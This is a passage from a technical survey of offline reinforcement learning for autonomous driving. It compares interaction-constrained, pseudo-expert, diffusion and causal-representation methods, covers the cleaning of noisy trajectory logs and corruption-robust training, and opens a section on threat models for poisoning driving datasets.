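The gap between 0.69 and −2.30 is 3.00 before rounding, which is the interaction shift calculated above.

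The subtraction works only if both classifiers train on the same candidate paths. The proof also assumes that the classifiers are ideal and that every path compared has some support in the log. Real classifiers must generalise from similar scenes, and their estimates are probably least reliable for the rarest combinations, which are the most important for the penalty to identify.

The policy then maximises

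Q_low − λ_E C_E − λ_I C_I − λ_BC × (cloning error)

Q_low is the mean estimate of five critics minus one standard deviation. C_E penalises unusual paths, and C_I is the amount by which the interaction shift exceeds a tolerance. The weights λ set the strength of each term.

With a tolerance of 1, the merge has a C_I of 2.00. If λ_I is 1 and the other terms are ignored, its score falls from 8.2 to 6.2, still above the 5 for waiting. If λ_I is 2, the score falls to 4.2 and the policy waits. A suitable weight therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

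### ICDP on nuPlan

Selim and colleagues trained on about 741,000 examples from the nuPlan logs, each with a 3.2-second path as its action. They compared cloning, offline reinforcement learning without the interaction constraint, and ICDP, using the same network and data for all three. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation on three sets of test scenes.

| Test set and traffic | Cloning | Offline RL | ICDP |
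|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, replayed | 89.8 ± 1.2 | 89.4 ± 1.74 | 91.3 ± 1.91 |
| Val14, reactive | 82.4 ± 1.09 | 83.4 ± 2.11 | 84.3 ± 2.04 |
| Test14-Hard, replayed | 78.42 ± 0.69 | 78.75 ± 0.75 | 78.34 ± 1.03 |
| Test14-Hard, reactive | 68.21 ± 0.95 | 70.07 ± 1.08 | 72.87 ± 2.01 |
| Test14-Random, replayed | 91.98 ± 0.62 | 90.74 ± 0.70 | 93.33 ± 0.85 |
| Test14-Random, reactive | 82.71 ± 0.53 | 83.02 ± 1.08 | 86.34 ± 1.18 |

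ICDP's largest gains over plain offline reinforcement learning come in reactive traffic, where an interaction constraint should help most. It scores 2.8 points higher on Test14-Hard and 3.3 points higher on Test14-Random. In replayed traffic on Test14-Hard, it scores slightly below both alternatives.

The standard deviations cover ten checkpoints saved 2,000 steps apart. They measure how much the score fluctuates during training, but not how much it would change if training were repeated from different random weights.

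Selim and colleagues also chose λ_E and λ_I by comparing average scores on Test14-Hard and Test14-Random, the sets with the largest reactive gains. On Val14, which was not used in that comparison, ICDP's reactive lead is only 0.9 points, well within the spread. The benefit on new scenes may therefore be smaller than in the headline results. They describe the plain version as unconstrained, and if it also lacks the penalty on unusual paths, some of ICDP's gain may come from that penalty.

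The reactive scores depend on how the simulated drivers behave. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains that nuPlan's reactive cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. These cars brake after someone merges in front of them but do not open a gap beforehand. *CaRL* (2025) reports that recorded human drives score 93.5 on Val14 when the traffic is replayed and only 80.3 when it follows IDM. ICDP's 84.3 is above the human score in IDM traffic, but the human drives are recordings and cannot respond to traffic that now moves differently. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites Hagedorn and colleagues as finding that IDM traffic makes planners look better than learned traffic does, and that it can change their ranking.

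Selim and colleagues also tested ICDP on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactions. It scored 62.7 overall, against 61.8 for Flow Planner, the best of four earlier planners. It did best in heavy traffic and with jaywalking pedestrians, but when the car had to nudge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8 to Flow Planner's 73.0. If such manoeuvres are rare in the log, support penalties might discourage them. But the comparison does not include a clone with ICDP's own network, so the weakness could also come from the underlying policy.

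The truck trials described earlier were only qualitative, so they do not settle these questions.

### What fixed traffic leaves out

ICDP does not need to predict how other drivers would respond to a candidate path, so it avoids the errors of a prediction model. But it evaluates each candidate against recorded traffic that was responding to the original driver's path.

In the merge example, the driver behind held speed while the human waited. That driver may have been unwilling to yield, in which case merging would have been dangerous and the penalty is right. Or the driver may have held speed only because nobody tried to merge, and would have yielded to a car that did. The penalty before any tolerance is 3.00 in both cases, because how the driver would have responded to a merge attempt cannot be determined from the log.

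Selim and colleagues prove that the average interaction shift equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the behaviour of the traffic after the logged path with its behaviour after the candidate path. If the driver behind can only hold speed or yield, the average for replacing the wait with a merge is

0.60 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.03) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.97) = 1.44

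The measure is high whenever the candidate would change what others do, whether the change is dangerous or helpful. A car that slows early to let a lorry merge changes the lorry's behaviour, so ICDP may penalise courteous driving as well as reckless driving. The critic has to distinguish the two, and the tolerance allows some useful influence on other drivers.

The interaction shift can also be too low for a dangerous path. It is zero if the other road users' recorded movements are as likely after the candidate path as after the logged one, even if the candidate would hit one of them. Only the critic and the penalty on unusual paths can then discourage the policy from choosing that path.

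As a next step, Selim and colleagues propose further training with closed-loop feedback, which would expose the policy to responses that the logs do not contain, although training would no longer be strictly offline.

### Following an expert when the logged driving is poor

ICDP relies on the logged driving being good enough for the new policy to stay close to it. Noguchi and Yamamoto could not rely on this, because they generated their data with noisy driving policies that often crashed. A term that pulled the new policy towards those actions would also teach it to copy the crashes.

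Their solution, pseudo-expert regularisation, takes its guidance from a separate set of human drives through the same scenes. For each position the car reaches in the dataset, the program finds the two nearest points on the human's route. It interpolates between the paths that the human drove from those points, then selects the most similar of the policy's 4,096 possible paths. Training aims to increase

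A(s, a) log π(a, given s) + α log π(a_E, given s)

The advantage A(s, a) is the Q-value of path a minus the policy's average Q-value in situation s, and π is the probability the policy gives a path. The second term raises the probability of the expert-like path a_E, and α controls how strongly.

Noguchi and Yamamoto tested the policy in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders camera images from recorded nuScenes drives. They used 137 ordinary scenes and 20 emergencies, such as a vehicle approaching head-on or stopped in the lane. Every version in the table builds on VADv2, a camera-based planner.

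| Training method | Collisions in ordinary scenes | Route completed | Collisions in emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Pseudo-expert cloning only | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Offline RL with cloning of logged actions | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL with the pseudo-expert | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| The same method, with half the data from random driving | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |

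Most of the fall in emergency collisions came from better imitation. Cloning the pseudo-expert without a critic reduced the collision rate from 65.9 to 38.2 per cent, and offline reinforcement learning lowered it further to 29.9 per cent. The critic seems to have helped more in ordinary driving, where route completion rose from 31.8 to 52.8 per cent.

Cloning the logged actions gave the lowest emergency collision rate but the worst route completion. Noguchi and Yamamoto describe the cloned policy as overly conservative. Excessive caution cannot fully explain these results, because the policy still collided in 69.3 per cent of ordinary scenes.

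The choice of logged data had a large effect. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that random driving contains so many implausible swerves that going straight looks good by comparison, even when the car should stop. This would explain why the policy trained partly on random driving completed the most ordinary routes but collided in 74.7 per cent of emergencies.

The pattern is not always easy to explain. With α at 0.2, a mixture of data from two noise levels led to emergency collisions in 28.1 per cent of runs, but adding data with an even lower noise level raised this to 51.2 per cent. Each mixture has one reported result, so some of the difference may be due to chance variation in training.

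The expert-like path also depends only on the car's position. If the car reaches a junction two seconds later than the human did, the nearest human path may lead into a gap that has since closed. The term that encourages this path doesn't account for other vehicles, so the critic again has to detect the conflict.

### DiDrive and the attention given to danger

A policy can also fail in traffic because it gives too little weight to the one vehicle that matters. *DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a method for emphasising nearby hazards with a new method for keeping the policy close to the logged actions.

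DiDrive uses a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and turns it into a driving action in a series of small corrections. Before these corrections begin, a risk-gated encoder weights the surrounding vehicles by position:

weight = σ((L − x) ÷ κ₁) × σ((W − |y|) ÷ κ₂), if the vehicle is ahead, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the distance ahead, y is the sideways offset, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. L and W set the range of attention, and κ₁ and κ₂ set how gradually the weight falls off. If L = 30 metres, W = 4, κ₁ = 5 and κ₂ = 1, a lorry 10 metres directly ahead has a weight of 0.96 and one 60 metres ahead has a weight of 0.002. A further gate adjusts the combined inputs according to the car's speed, its position in the lane, the gap ahead and the relative speed.

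Some strong signals are false alarms, such as those caused by a vehicle in the opposite lane. A second module, the contextual modulator, uses the whole scene to suppress these false alarms.

To improve on the logged driving, DiDrive estimates a density ratio w for each record, which is the share of that situation and action under an improved policy divided by its share in the log. Suppose a quarter of the drivers in one situation braked early, with a weight of 3, and the rest braked late, with a weight of 1/3. The weighted shares are then 75 per cent early and 25 per cent late. Guo and colleagues use these weights to guide the diffusion process, so this stage of training does not need Q-values for unlogged actions. They also limit the influence of extreme values, because the penalty for a crash is 100 points and could otherwise dominate training.

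When driving, the policy generates 32 candidate actions and takes the one with the highest average score from several critics. So, like BCQ, it can still choose an action that isn't in the logged data if the critics overrate it.

Guo and colleagues used the CARLA simulator, with a dataset of 1.1 million time steps from the map Town03. Expert policies generated 80 per cent of the data and random policies generated the rest. They tested each method in 100 episodes per setting, on Town03 and on Town05, a map absent from the training data. The table gives success rates for DiDrive and four of the baselines, including Diffusion-QL, an earlier diffusion policy guided by a critic.

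| Method | Town03, 20 vehicles | Town03, 60 vehicles | Town05, 60 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 77% | 33% | 58% |
| CQL | 86% | 74% | 70% |
| TD3+BC | 87% | 72% | 35% |
| Diffusion-QL | 90% | 77% | 66% |
| DiDrive | 92% | 85% | 81% |

DiDrive had the highest success rate in all six combinations of map and traffic density. That consistency is more convincing than any single comparison, since with only 100 episodes, its 8-point lead over Diffusion-QL in dense Town03 traffic could be due to chance. Success means avoiding collisions and staying on the road for 1,000 time steps, so a policy does not have to reach a destination. IQL did better in Town05, the unfamiliar town, which suggests that Town05 may be easier in some respects.

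The density-ratio method contributes more to the result than the risk modules do. In dense Town03 traffic, removing it cut the success rate from 85 to 44 per cent, while removing both risk modules cut it to 78 per cent. Keeping the risk-gated encoder but removing the contextual modulator cut it to 67 per cent, so emphasising hazards without filtering out false alarms was worse than using neither module. The full system's medium-density row in this comparison repeats the success rate and reward from Town05, probably by mistake, but the dense-traffic figures match the main results.

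The encoder's formula gives zero weight to any vehicle behind the car, which is a drawback in the merge example because the vehicle that might not yield is behind it. The policy also receives laser-scanner measurements, which may show that vehicle, but the part of the network designed to emphasise dangerous vehicles gives it no weight. Guo and colleagues name two other limits: the repeated diffusion steps take time, and they have tested the system only in simulation.

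### FUSION and situations that should look alike

An older approach changes how the policy represents the scene. *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces FUSION, which keeps safety separate from reward by recording a cost for collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Its policy is a transformer that predicts an action from recent observations, a target for future reward and a limit on future cost.

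FUSION adds two tasks to its training. In the first, a world model predicts the next reward, cost and parts of the scene from earlier variables that may have caused them. The other task, bisimulation learning, compares pairs of situations by their consequences:

d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + λ|c₁ − c₂| + γ W₂(next₁, next₂)

The letters r and c stand for reward and cost, and W₂ measures the distance between the predicted next situations. Training adjusts the network so that situations with similar consequences have similar internal representations. Two approaches to a stopped lorry should then have similar representations even if the buildings beside the road differ. Training should also make the policy less likely to depend on a misleading cue, such as a dashboard light, if the log contains the same hazard with and without that cue.

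Lin and colleagues tested FUSION in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator, using 2,000 drives by IDM drivers of varied aggression. With this imperfect data, FUSION succeeded in 90 per cent of episodes and had an average cost of 0.52. The best offline baseline, BCQ with a cost limit, succeeded in 79 per cent and had a cost of 0.89. When the test traffic was 1.5 times denser than the training traffic, FUSION succeeded in 82 per cent of episodes, the best imitation baseline in 59 per cent and BCQ in 39 per cent.

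Some of the baseline costs are as high as 19.16. Most of such a total must come from speeding, because a collision or departure from the road adds only 1 to the cost and ends the episode. The success rate is a better guide to crashes in these tests.

In dense traffic, success fell to 24 per cent without the world model and to 8 per cent without bisimulation learning. These results support using both training tasks, but they do not show that the network found true causes, because it derives the links between variables from its attention weights, which can also reflect correlation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that bisimulation learning needs varied data to predict what happens next.

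FUSION may also be open to the optimism bias that Villaflor and colleagues describe, which they consider a problem for any method that conditions its actions on a desired return. At each step, FUSION raises its reward target if its prediction is higher and lowers its cost target if its prediction is lower. If smooth merges in the log depended on a driver who yielded, conditioning on high reward and low cost could still lead the policy to merge.

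### What each method constrains

The four methods act on different parts of the decision, so they would handle the merge differently. The pseudo-expert pulls the car towards the path that a human drove at that spot, whatever the driver behind is doing now. ICDP penalises the merge if the log contains few cases of merging in front of a driver who held speed. DiDrive keeps the policy close to logged actions that earned high rewards and emphasises danger ahead. FUSION can treat a yielding driver and an unyielding one as different situations if the log contains both and the inputs show the difference.

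| Method | What it constrains | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-expert regularisation | The car's path | Good human drives through the same scenes | Traffic that has moved since the human passed |
| ICDP | The pairing of the car's path with the traffic's | Recorded paths of the surrounding road users | Drivers who would have responded differently to the new path |
| DiDrive | The action, with extra weight on nearby risk | Logged actions worth repeating, and reliable risk measurements | A hazard from behind |
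| FUSION | The internal representation of the scene | Varied records of rewards, costs and next situations | Causes that the log never separates from other cues |

The success rates and scores can't be compared across these methods, because each experiment used a different simulator, dataset and definition of success. A developer can still choose a method based on the failures seen in testing. If the car makes ordinary manoeuvres at the wrong moment for the surrounding traffic, an interaction constraint is the most direct remedy. If the logged drivers often crash, the developer first needs better examples to imitate, because an interaction constraint would keep the policy close to the interactions that led to those crashes.

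## Repairing noisy logs and training on what remains

All the methods so far treat the log as accurate. If tracking software mixes up two cars behind a merging driver, an interaction constraint will evaluate the merge against traffic that was never there. Accidental errors can enter at any stage between the sensor and the training tuple. Later stages use the output of earlier ones, so a small error in a position can become a large error in an action or a reward.

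### How an error spreads through the records

If the tracking system in the earlier example places the lorry eight metres too far ahead in every snapshot, the speeds are still right, because a constant error cancels when the program subtracts one position from the next. But when the true gap is 10 metres and the car is closing at 5 metres per second, the logged time to collision is 3.6 seconds instead of 2, so a penalty that starts at 2.5 seconds does not apply.

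Timing errors affect calculated speeds. Suppose two snapshots are taken 0.1 seconds apart, and the second pairs the car's current position with the lorry's position from 0.1 seconds earlier. The lorry travels 2 metres in that time, so the gap seems to fall from 40 to 37.5 metres when it really fell to 39.5. The apparent closing speed is 25 metres per second instead of 5, and the apparent time to collision is 1.5 seconds, so the reward formula penalises a driver who did nothing wrong.

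A constant delay between logged situations and actions is harder to spot. If the log shows every action half a second late, a driver who began braking at 40 metres appears to have begun at 37.5, and a policy cloned from the log learns to brake late.

Logs can also omit road users. Guillen-Perez's state lists the 15 nearest road users and fills any spare rows with zeros. If a parked van hides a cyclist from the sensors, the row the cyclist would have filled holds zeros or a more distant road user, as if there were no cyclist. A driver who brakes for the cyclist then seems to brake for no reason.

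### Small position errors, large acceleration errors

A program can estimate acceleration from three successive positions along the road:

a = (x₋₁ − 2x₀ + x₊₁) ÷ Δt²

Here x₀ is the current position, x₋₁ and x₊₁ are the positions just before and after it, and Δt is the time between snapshots. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances add up. The middle position counts four times because the formula doubles it. The standard deviation of the acceleration error is therefore

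√(1 + 4 + 1) × σ ÷ Δt² ≈ 2.45σ ÷ Δt²

At ten snapshots per second, Δt² is 0.01. Position errors of 0.10 metres then give an acceleration error of about 24.5 metres per second squared. That is more than three times the 7 metres per second squared at which a car might brake on a dry road. Errors of 0.01 metres still give 2.45 metres per second squared, which is comparable to ordinary braking.

These errors tend to alternate in sign. A position 0.10 metres too far forward adds 10 to the first acceleration calculated from it, subtracts 20 from the second and adds 10 to the third.

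Real tracking errors often persist from one snapshot to the next, which reduces the error in the calculated acceleration. If the correlation between errors is 0.9 one snapshot apart and 0.81 two apart, position errors of 0.10 metres give an acceleration error of about 6.5 metres per second squared, which is still close to the deceleration of an emergency stop.

Guillen-Perez's comfort penalty uses squared acceleration, which causes a further problem because errors that average to zero no longer do so once squared. With an acceleration error of 2.45, perfectly steady driving appears to have an average squared acceleration of 6, so the formula penalises it for discomfort that passengers did not feel.

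### Errors in the NGSIM recordings

NGSIM, the source of AD4RL's human recordings, extracted vehicle positions from video. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) describes a driver who apparently switched between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. The recorded speeds also bunched around certain values, as if drivers jumped from one preferred speed to another, but the study attributes this to the measurement method.

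*Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) reports similar patterns in the US-101 data that AD4RL uses, and infers that data processing caused them. Data from another NGSIM site, the I-80 motorway, have the same kind of problem. *Learning the smoothness of noisy curves with application to online curve estimation* (2020) finds the I-80 speed curves too erratic to be physically realistic, and notes that the distances, speeds and accelerations in NGSIM do not agree with one another.

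Lee and colleagues list error correction among the steps they took to prepare the US-101 data but do not describe the correction, so it is unclear how much of this noise reached the seven methods they compared.

Newer recordings need similar treatment. *Beyond Lanes* (2026), a study of traffic that does not keep to lanes, smooths every video track before calculating speeds and accelerations, because small position errors often lead to values that no vehicle could produce.

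### Cleaning without erasing emergencies

Smoothing replaces each position with a weighted average of its neighbours. In the simplest version, a moving average over ten snapshots, position errors of 0.10 metres give an acceleration error of 2.0 metres per second squared instead of 24.5. But it also spreads out real braking, so a driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared for half a second seems to brake at no more than 4. If the average includes both earlier and later positions, the braking also seems to start nearly half a second early, perhaps before the hazard appeared.

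*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares the Waymo dataset with independent recordings of robotaxis in Phoenix and finds that it contains too few short gaps and sharp decelerations. The study advises researchers to consider smoothing artefacts, but it cannot isolate the cause because the two datasets differ in place, period and sensors. Whatever the cause, a policy trained on the Waymo data may have few examples of emergency braking to learn from.

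A large error in one position distorts smoothing by pulling the average towards it. *Second-order models and traffic data from mobile sensors* (2012) recommends removing such outliers first, or repeating the smoothing with less weight on points that fit badly. Montanino and Punzo's four-step repair for NGSIM, a traffic research benchmark, removes impossible accelerations while keeping the recorded quantities consistent. Its settings are tuned to NGSIM, so a developer with different sensors would have to choose new ones.

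Clipping replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself, so no timesteps have to be removed from a sequence. Guillen-Perez clips acceleration to between −10 and 8 metres per second squared and steering angles to between −0.8 and 0.8 radians. These acceleration limits should preserve almost all real emergency braking, whereas a lower limit of −5 would record an emergency stop as firm ordinary braking.

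Wide limits also let a lot of noise through, since errors with a standard deviation of 2.45 would almost never reach them. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 24.5, clipping would move about 71 per cent of the records of steady driving to a limit. Those records would pair maximum braking or acceleration with a next state in which the car's speed had hardly changed. A critic could learn from them that full braking does not slow the car. Guillen-Perez's best clone was also trained with extra weight on rare actions, which would increase the influence of any such false extremes.

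Deleting bad records avoids false values but leaves gaps. If a program deletes 1 per cent of records at random, about 60 per cent of 90-step scenes lose at least one. Methods that treat a sequence of controls as one action cannot use a sequence with a gap, and a program that doesn't check for gaps may treat the records on either side as consecutive. A rule that deletes every acceleration below −6 also deletes emergency stops, so the critic has to extrapolate the results of hard braking from other data.

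Down-weighting a suspicious record reduces its influence without removing it. *Self-Supervised Data Quality Scoring for Offline RL in Driving*, a Stanford student project by Gasiorowski, tests one way to find such records. He altered 10, 30 or 50 per cent of a dataset from the CARLA simulator, for example by swapping in plausible actions from elsewhere. He then trained networks to score how well each record fits the rest, and removed a record if more than half of the networks flagged it.

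With ten networks, the detection score (AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.86 at 10 per cent corruption and 0.61 at 50 per cent. Accuracy at 10 per cent corruption was 91 per cent, but flagging nothing would have been 90 per cent accurate. The AUC for ten networks at 30 per cent corruption is 0.76 in one table and 0.82 in another. The project reports no driving results, so it does not show that filtering improves a policy.

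Gasiorowski proposes weighting each record by 1 minus the confidence that it is corrupt, instead of removing suspect records. He also points out that real datasets contain rare but valid manoeuvres, which either approach could wrongly discard or down-weight. If eight of ten networks flag a genuine emergency stop as corrupt, a majority vote deletes it, while a weight based only on the share of flags leaves it with a fifth of its normal influence.

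The car's later movement can help distinguish real braking from a position error. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for half a second leaves the car 4 metres per second slower. The false accelerations from one wrong position (10, −20 and 10) cancel out, so the speed afterwards is unchanged. A developer can run this check before cleaning the log, and keep the original positions so that reviewers can recheck doubtful cases.

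### Robust IQL

Cleaning will miss some errors, so the training method also has to tolerate them. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that implicit Q-learning (IQL) withstood most kinds of corruption better than other offline methods. When they kept IQL's value estimation but trained the policy to maximize the Q-value directly, its return fell to almost zero, far below that of a policy trained by behavior cloning. They conclude that IQL resists corruption mainly because its policy copies logged actions, with more weight on the better ones.

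IQL did badly when the next states were wrong. If the tracker loses a lorry for one snapshot, the next state may show an empty road, which makes the critic's target r + γV(s′) far too high. In Yang and colleagues' tests, wrong next states produced many extreme targets, while wrong rewards barely changed the distribution of targets. Their method, Robust IQL, makes three changes to IQL.

It first normalises each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated over the states and next states together. This puts inputs such as a 40-metre gap and a 0.2-metre lane offset on similar scales, so inputs with large values are less likely to dominate training.

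The critic then uses the Huber loss instead of the squared error. For a difference x between target and estimate, the loss is

x² ÷ 2δ if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ ÷ 2 otherwise

Once an error exceeds δ, increasing it further does not increase its influence on the estimate. Suppose nine records of the same merge have a target of 10, and a tracking error gives a tenth record a target of −50. Minimizing squared error gives an estimate of 4, the average, while minimizing the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 9.89.

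This protection can be dangerous if the tenth record is real. When one merge in ten truly ends in a crash worth −50, the correct value of merging is 4, and waiting, worth 5, is better. The Huber estimate of 9.89 makes the policy merge. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss recovers nearly correct values, but their proof assumes that errors average to zero and that δ is suitable. By their formula, a smaller δ limits outliers more, but they describe the opposite when discussing their experiments. A developer should therefore check the code before setting δ.

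In the third change, Robust IQL trains K critics and takes a low quantile α of their estimates. Standard IQL trains two and takes the lower estimate, which penalizes records the critics disagree about. When the log contained wrong next states, however, repeatedly taking the minimum drove the values lower and lower. If five critics value a logged action at −3, 4, 9, 11 and 14, the minimum is −3, while the quantile at α = 0.25 is 4. Conservative ensembles usually use disagreement to penalize actions missing from the log, but Robust IQL uses it to penalize records in the log. It may therefore penalize a valid record of a rare emergency stop as well as a faulty record.

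### Results for each kind of corruption

Yang and colleagues tested simulated robots but no driving tasks. The robots included Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, which walk, hop and run respectively. In the main tests with random errors, they altered one part of the record in 30 per cent of the data. They either added noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions or next states, or replaced rewards with random values between −30 and 30. They chose this wide range for rewards because smaller random errors did little harm.

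In AntMaze, a sparse-reward task in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, they altered 20 per cent of the records and used weaker noise for states and next states. The table shows their scores averaged over the three robots and over four AntMaze datasets.

| Part altered | Clone | CQL | EDAC | IQL | Robust IQL | AntMaze, IQL | AntMaze, Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
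| States | 21.5 | 23.7 | 1.0 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 50.8 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 49.0 | 47.8 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 57.6 | 15.2 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 5.6 | 33.0 |
| Next states (dynamics) | 23.8 | 9.9 | 0.7 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 18.1 | 36.6 |

On the three robots, Robust IQL improves most on IQL when the next states are wrong, scoring about three times as high. When the actions are wrong, EDAC does better than Robust IQL on these robots, and plain IQL does about as well as Robust IQL in AntMaze. Wrong states are the hardest case for Robust IQL in both sets of tests. Behaviour cloning uses neither rewards nor next states, so errors in them cannot affect it, but it scores low throughout because the data includes a lot of poor behaviour.

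Tests that removed one change at a time fit this pattern. Normalisation helped with all four kinds of corruption. The quantile helped more with wrong states and actions, and the Huber loss helped more with wrong rewards and next states.

Robust IQL's advantage over behavior cloning narrows when the data is better. On mixtures of medium and expert data for the three robots, Robust IQL averaged 95.3, IQL 81.5 and cloning 69.3. When the walking robot's data contained incorrect states, cloning scored 106.2 and Robust IQL 101.3. Logs of competent drivers may be closer to these mixtures than to lower-quality data.

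The experiments probably favour Robust IQL. Yang and colleagues chose K, α and δ separately for each robot and kind of corruption but kept IQL's main settings fixed. A developer with a noisy log usually doesn't know which kind of error dominates, and has no error-free version to compare with.

Yang and colleagues also altered the state, action, reward and next state independently. In a driving log, the next state of one record is the state of the following one, and the program calculates actions and rewards from the same positions, so one tracking error can corrupt all four parts at once across several neighbouring records. Robust IQL still did best when the researchers tested all four kinds of corruption together, but they applied each kind separately at random. They leave linked errors to future work.

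Their theory also helps to explain why more of the same data may not help. The loss that corruption causes in IQL is at most

(2R ÷ (1 − γ)²) × √(Mζ ÷ N)

R is the largest possible reward, M measures how poorly the data covers the policy's behaviour, ζ is the total amount of corruption and N is the number of records. If a better sensor produces a quarter as much corruption, the bound halves. If the developer instead collects four times as much data with the old sensor, ζ and N both grow fourfold and the bound stays the same.

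### Learning from entirely wrong rewards

Some methods can tolerate far worse rewards than these. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward. On a hopping robot, a conservative method called ATAC often still learned to hop better than both a clone and the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than it did with the true rewards. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies on robot benchmarks, none of which involved driving.

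They attribute the result to what they call a survival instinct. A conservative method avoids actions that lead to situations outside the data, even several steps later. If the researchers stopped recording whenever the robot fell, the data contains nothing after a fall. The method assigns low value to situations missing from the data, so it avoids falling.

The same could happen with driving logs. Suppose a recording should last 90 steps, every recorded reward is zero, and the method counts each missing step as −1. A tailgater who crashes after 30 steps gets −60, while a careful driver who completes the recording gets 0. The policy learns to keep its distance, although none of the recorded rewards depends on distance. Adding a reward of 0.5 per step for tailgating would raise the tailgater's total only to −45.

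The result requires a sufficiently conservative method and data with what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. This means that, among policies that stay within the data, those that do best by the wrong reward also do well by the true one. Data from an optimal policy automatically has this bias, and data from mediocre policies can have it if better runs last longer.

The Bellman update adds no value after the record that ends a drive, so if every reward is zero, a crash carries no penalty. When Li and colleagues trained with wrong rewards, they removed such final records from the hopping and walking data, so the method treated what follows a fall as unknown.

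The effect weakened when the data came from many different policies, because a policy could then stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad. It also weakened when all the runs had the same length. On the running robot, where every run lasts 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the clone or the recorded behaviour. IQL was more tolerant than CQL, which failed almost completely on the walking robot. Normal Waymo scenes also have a fixed length, nine seconds, so any benefit would have to come from the quality of the driving.

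### How careful driving can hide a bad reward

Suppose a programming mistake reverses the sign of the danger penalty, so the formula rewards short gaps. If all the recorded drivers kept a safe distance, a strongly conservative policy has no tailgating to imitate. It drives well in tests, and the developer concludes that the reward works. Later the developer adds logs from more aggressive drivers to improve coverage. The formula gives their tailgating a higher reward, and the policy starts to follow too closely.

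More varied data can therefore make training worse if the reward is wrong, even though it gives a policy with a correct reward more to learn from. Li and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a check. They estimate the positive bias as

J* ÷ (J* − lowest score with a wrong reward)

J* is the best achievable score, and every score is calculated with the true reward. If J* is 100 and policies trained with zero, random and negated rewards score 80, 85 and 90, the estimate is 100 ÷ (100 − 80) = 5. If the lowest score is 20 instead, the estimate is 100 ÷ (100 − 20) = 1.25. A high estimate means that the data alone can produce good behaviour, so a good test score is little evidence that the reward is right.

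For driving, the developer would have to calculate these scores in closed-loop simulation, from collisions, route completion and other results measured independently of the training reward. If the test reused the formula with the reversed penalty, a tailgating policy would score well.

Li and colleagues also tried deleting every record with a safety cost from a robot safety benchmark and training ordinary conservative methods on the rest. The resulting policies mostly matched those from specialised safe methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. On a driving log, this filter works only if the log marks danger correctly. A near miss with a cyclist whom the sensors never detected is logged with no safety cost, so it stays in the training data as an example of safe driving.

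## Poisoning that lowers overall driving performance

A training method that tolerates random errors in 30 per cent of a log may still fail when an attacker alters 1 per cent of it, because the attacker can target the records that matter most. Some attackers want the policy to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, while others have the simpler aim of making it drive worse everywhere.

### Who could alter a driving log

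A threat model sets out who the attacker is, which data they can change, how much of it, and what they know. Several parties often handle driving data. A fleet operator records it, contractors may clean and label it, and a developer may add public datasets. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers train on openly shared records and that the attacker supplies or processes some of them.

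*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack by the number of altered trajectories if the attacker interferes during collection, and by the number of altered records if the attacker edits the finished dataset. A driver who deliberately brakes late at step 30 of a 90-step recording also changes the 60 steps that follow, but this counts as one altered trajectory. Someone who edits the stored braking rate at step 30 changes one record. A log of 10,000 such drives contains 900,000 records, so an attacker who edits 1 per cent of them could alter 9,000 different drives.

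Reward poisoning changes the scores so that bad driving looks good. Action poisoning changes the driver's recorded actions, and state poisoning changes the recorded situations in which the driver acted. If someone has tampered only with the rewards in a driving log, recomputing them from the original positions with the reward formula repairs them. This does not work if the positions are false.

An altered action may also contradict the next recorded state. If someone changes a logged braking rate from 1 to 6 metres per second squared, the car should lose 0.6 metres per second over the next tenth of a second, but the log shows a loss of 0.1. Changing it from 1 to 1.05 leaves a discrepancy of only 0.005 metres per second, which ordinary position errors would hide.

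Researchers cap the share of records an attacker can alter (the poisoning rate), the largest change to any one record, or the total change. They also make different assumptions about what the attacker can see, so damage figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Removing rare manoeuvres from the log

Zhou and colleagues' attack targets a dataset's coverage by finding the rarest behaviour sequences and altering them slightly to resemble common ones. In a driving log, it might make the few turns across traffic look like the straight driving that makes up most of the log.

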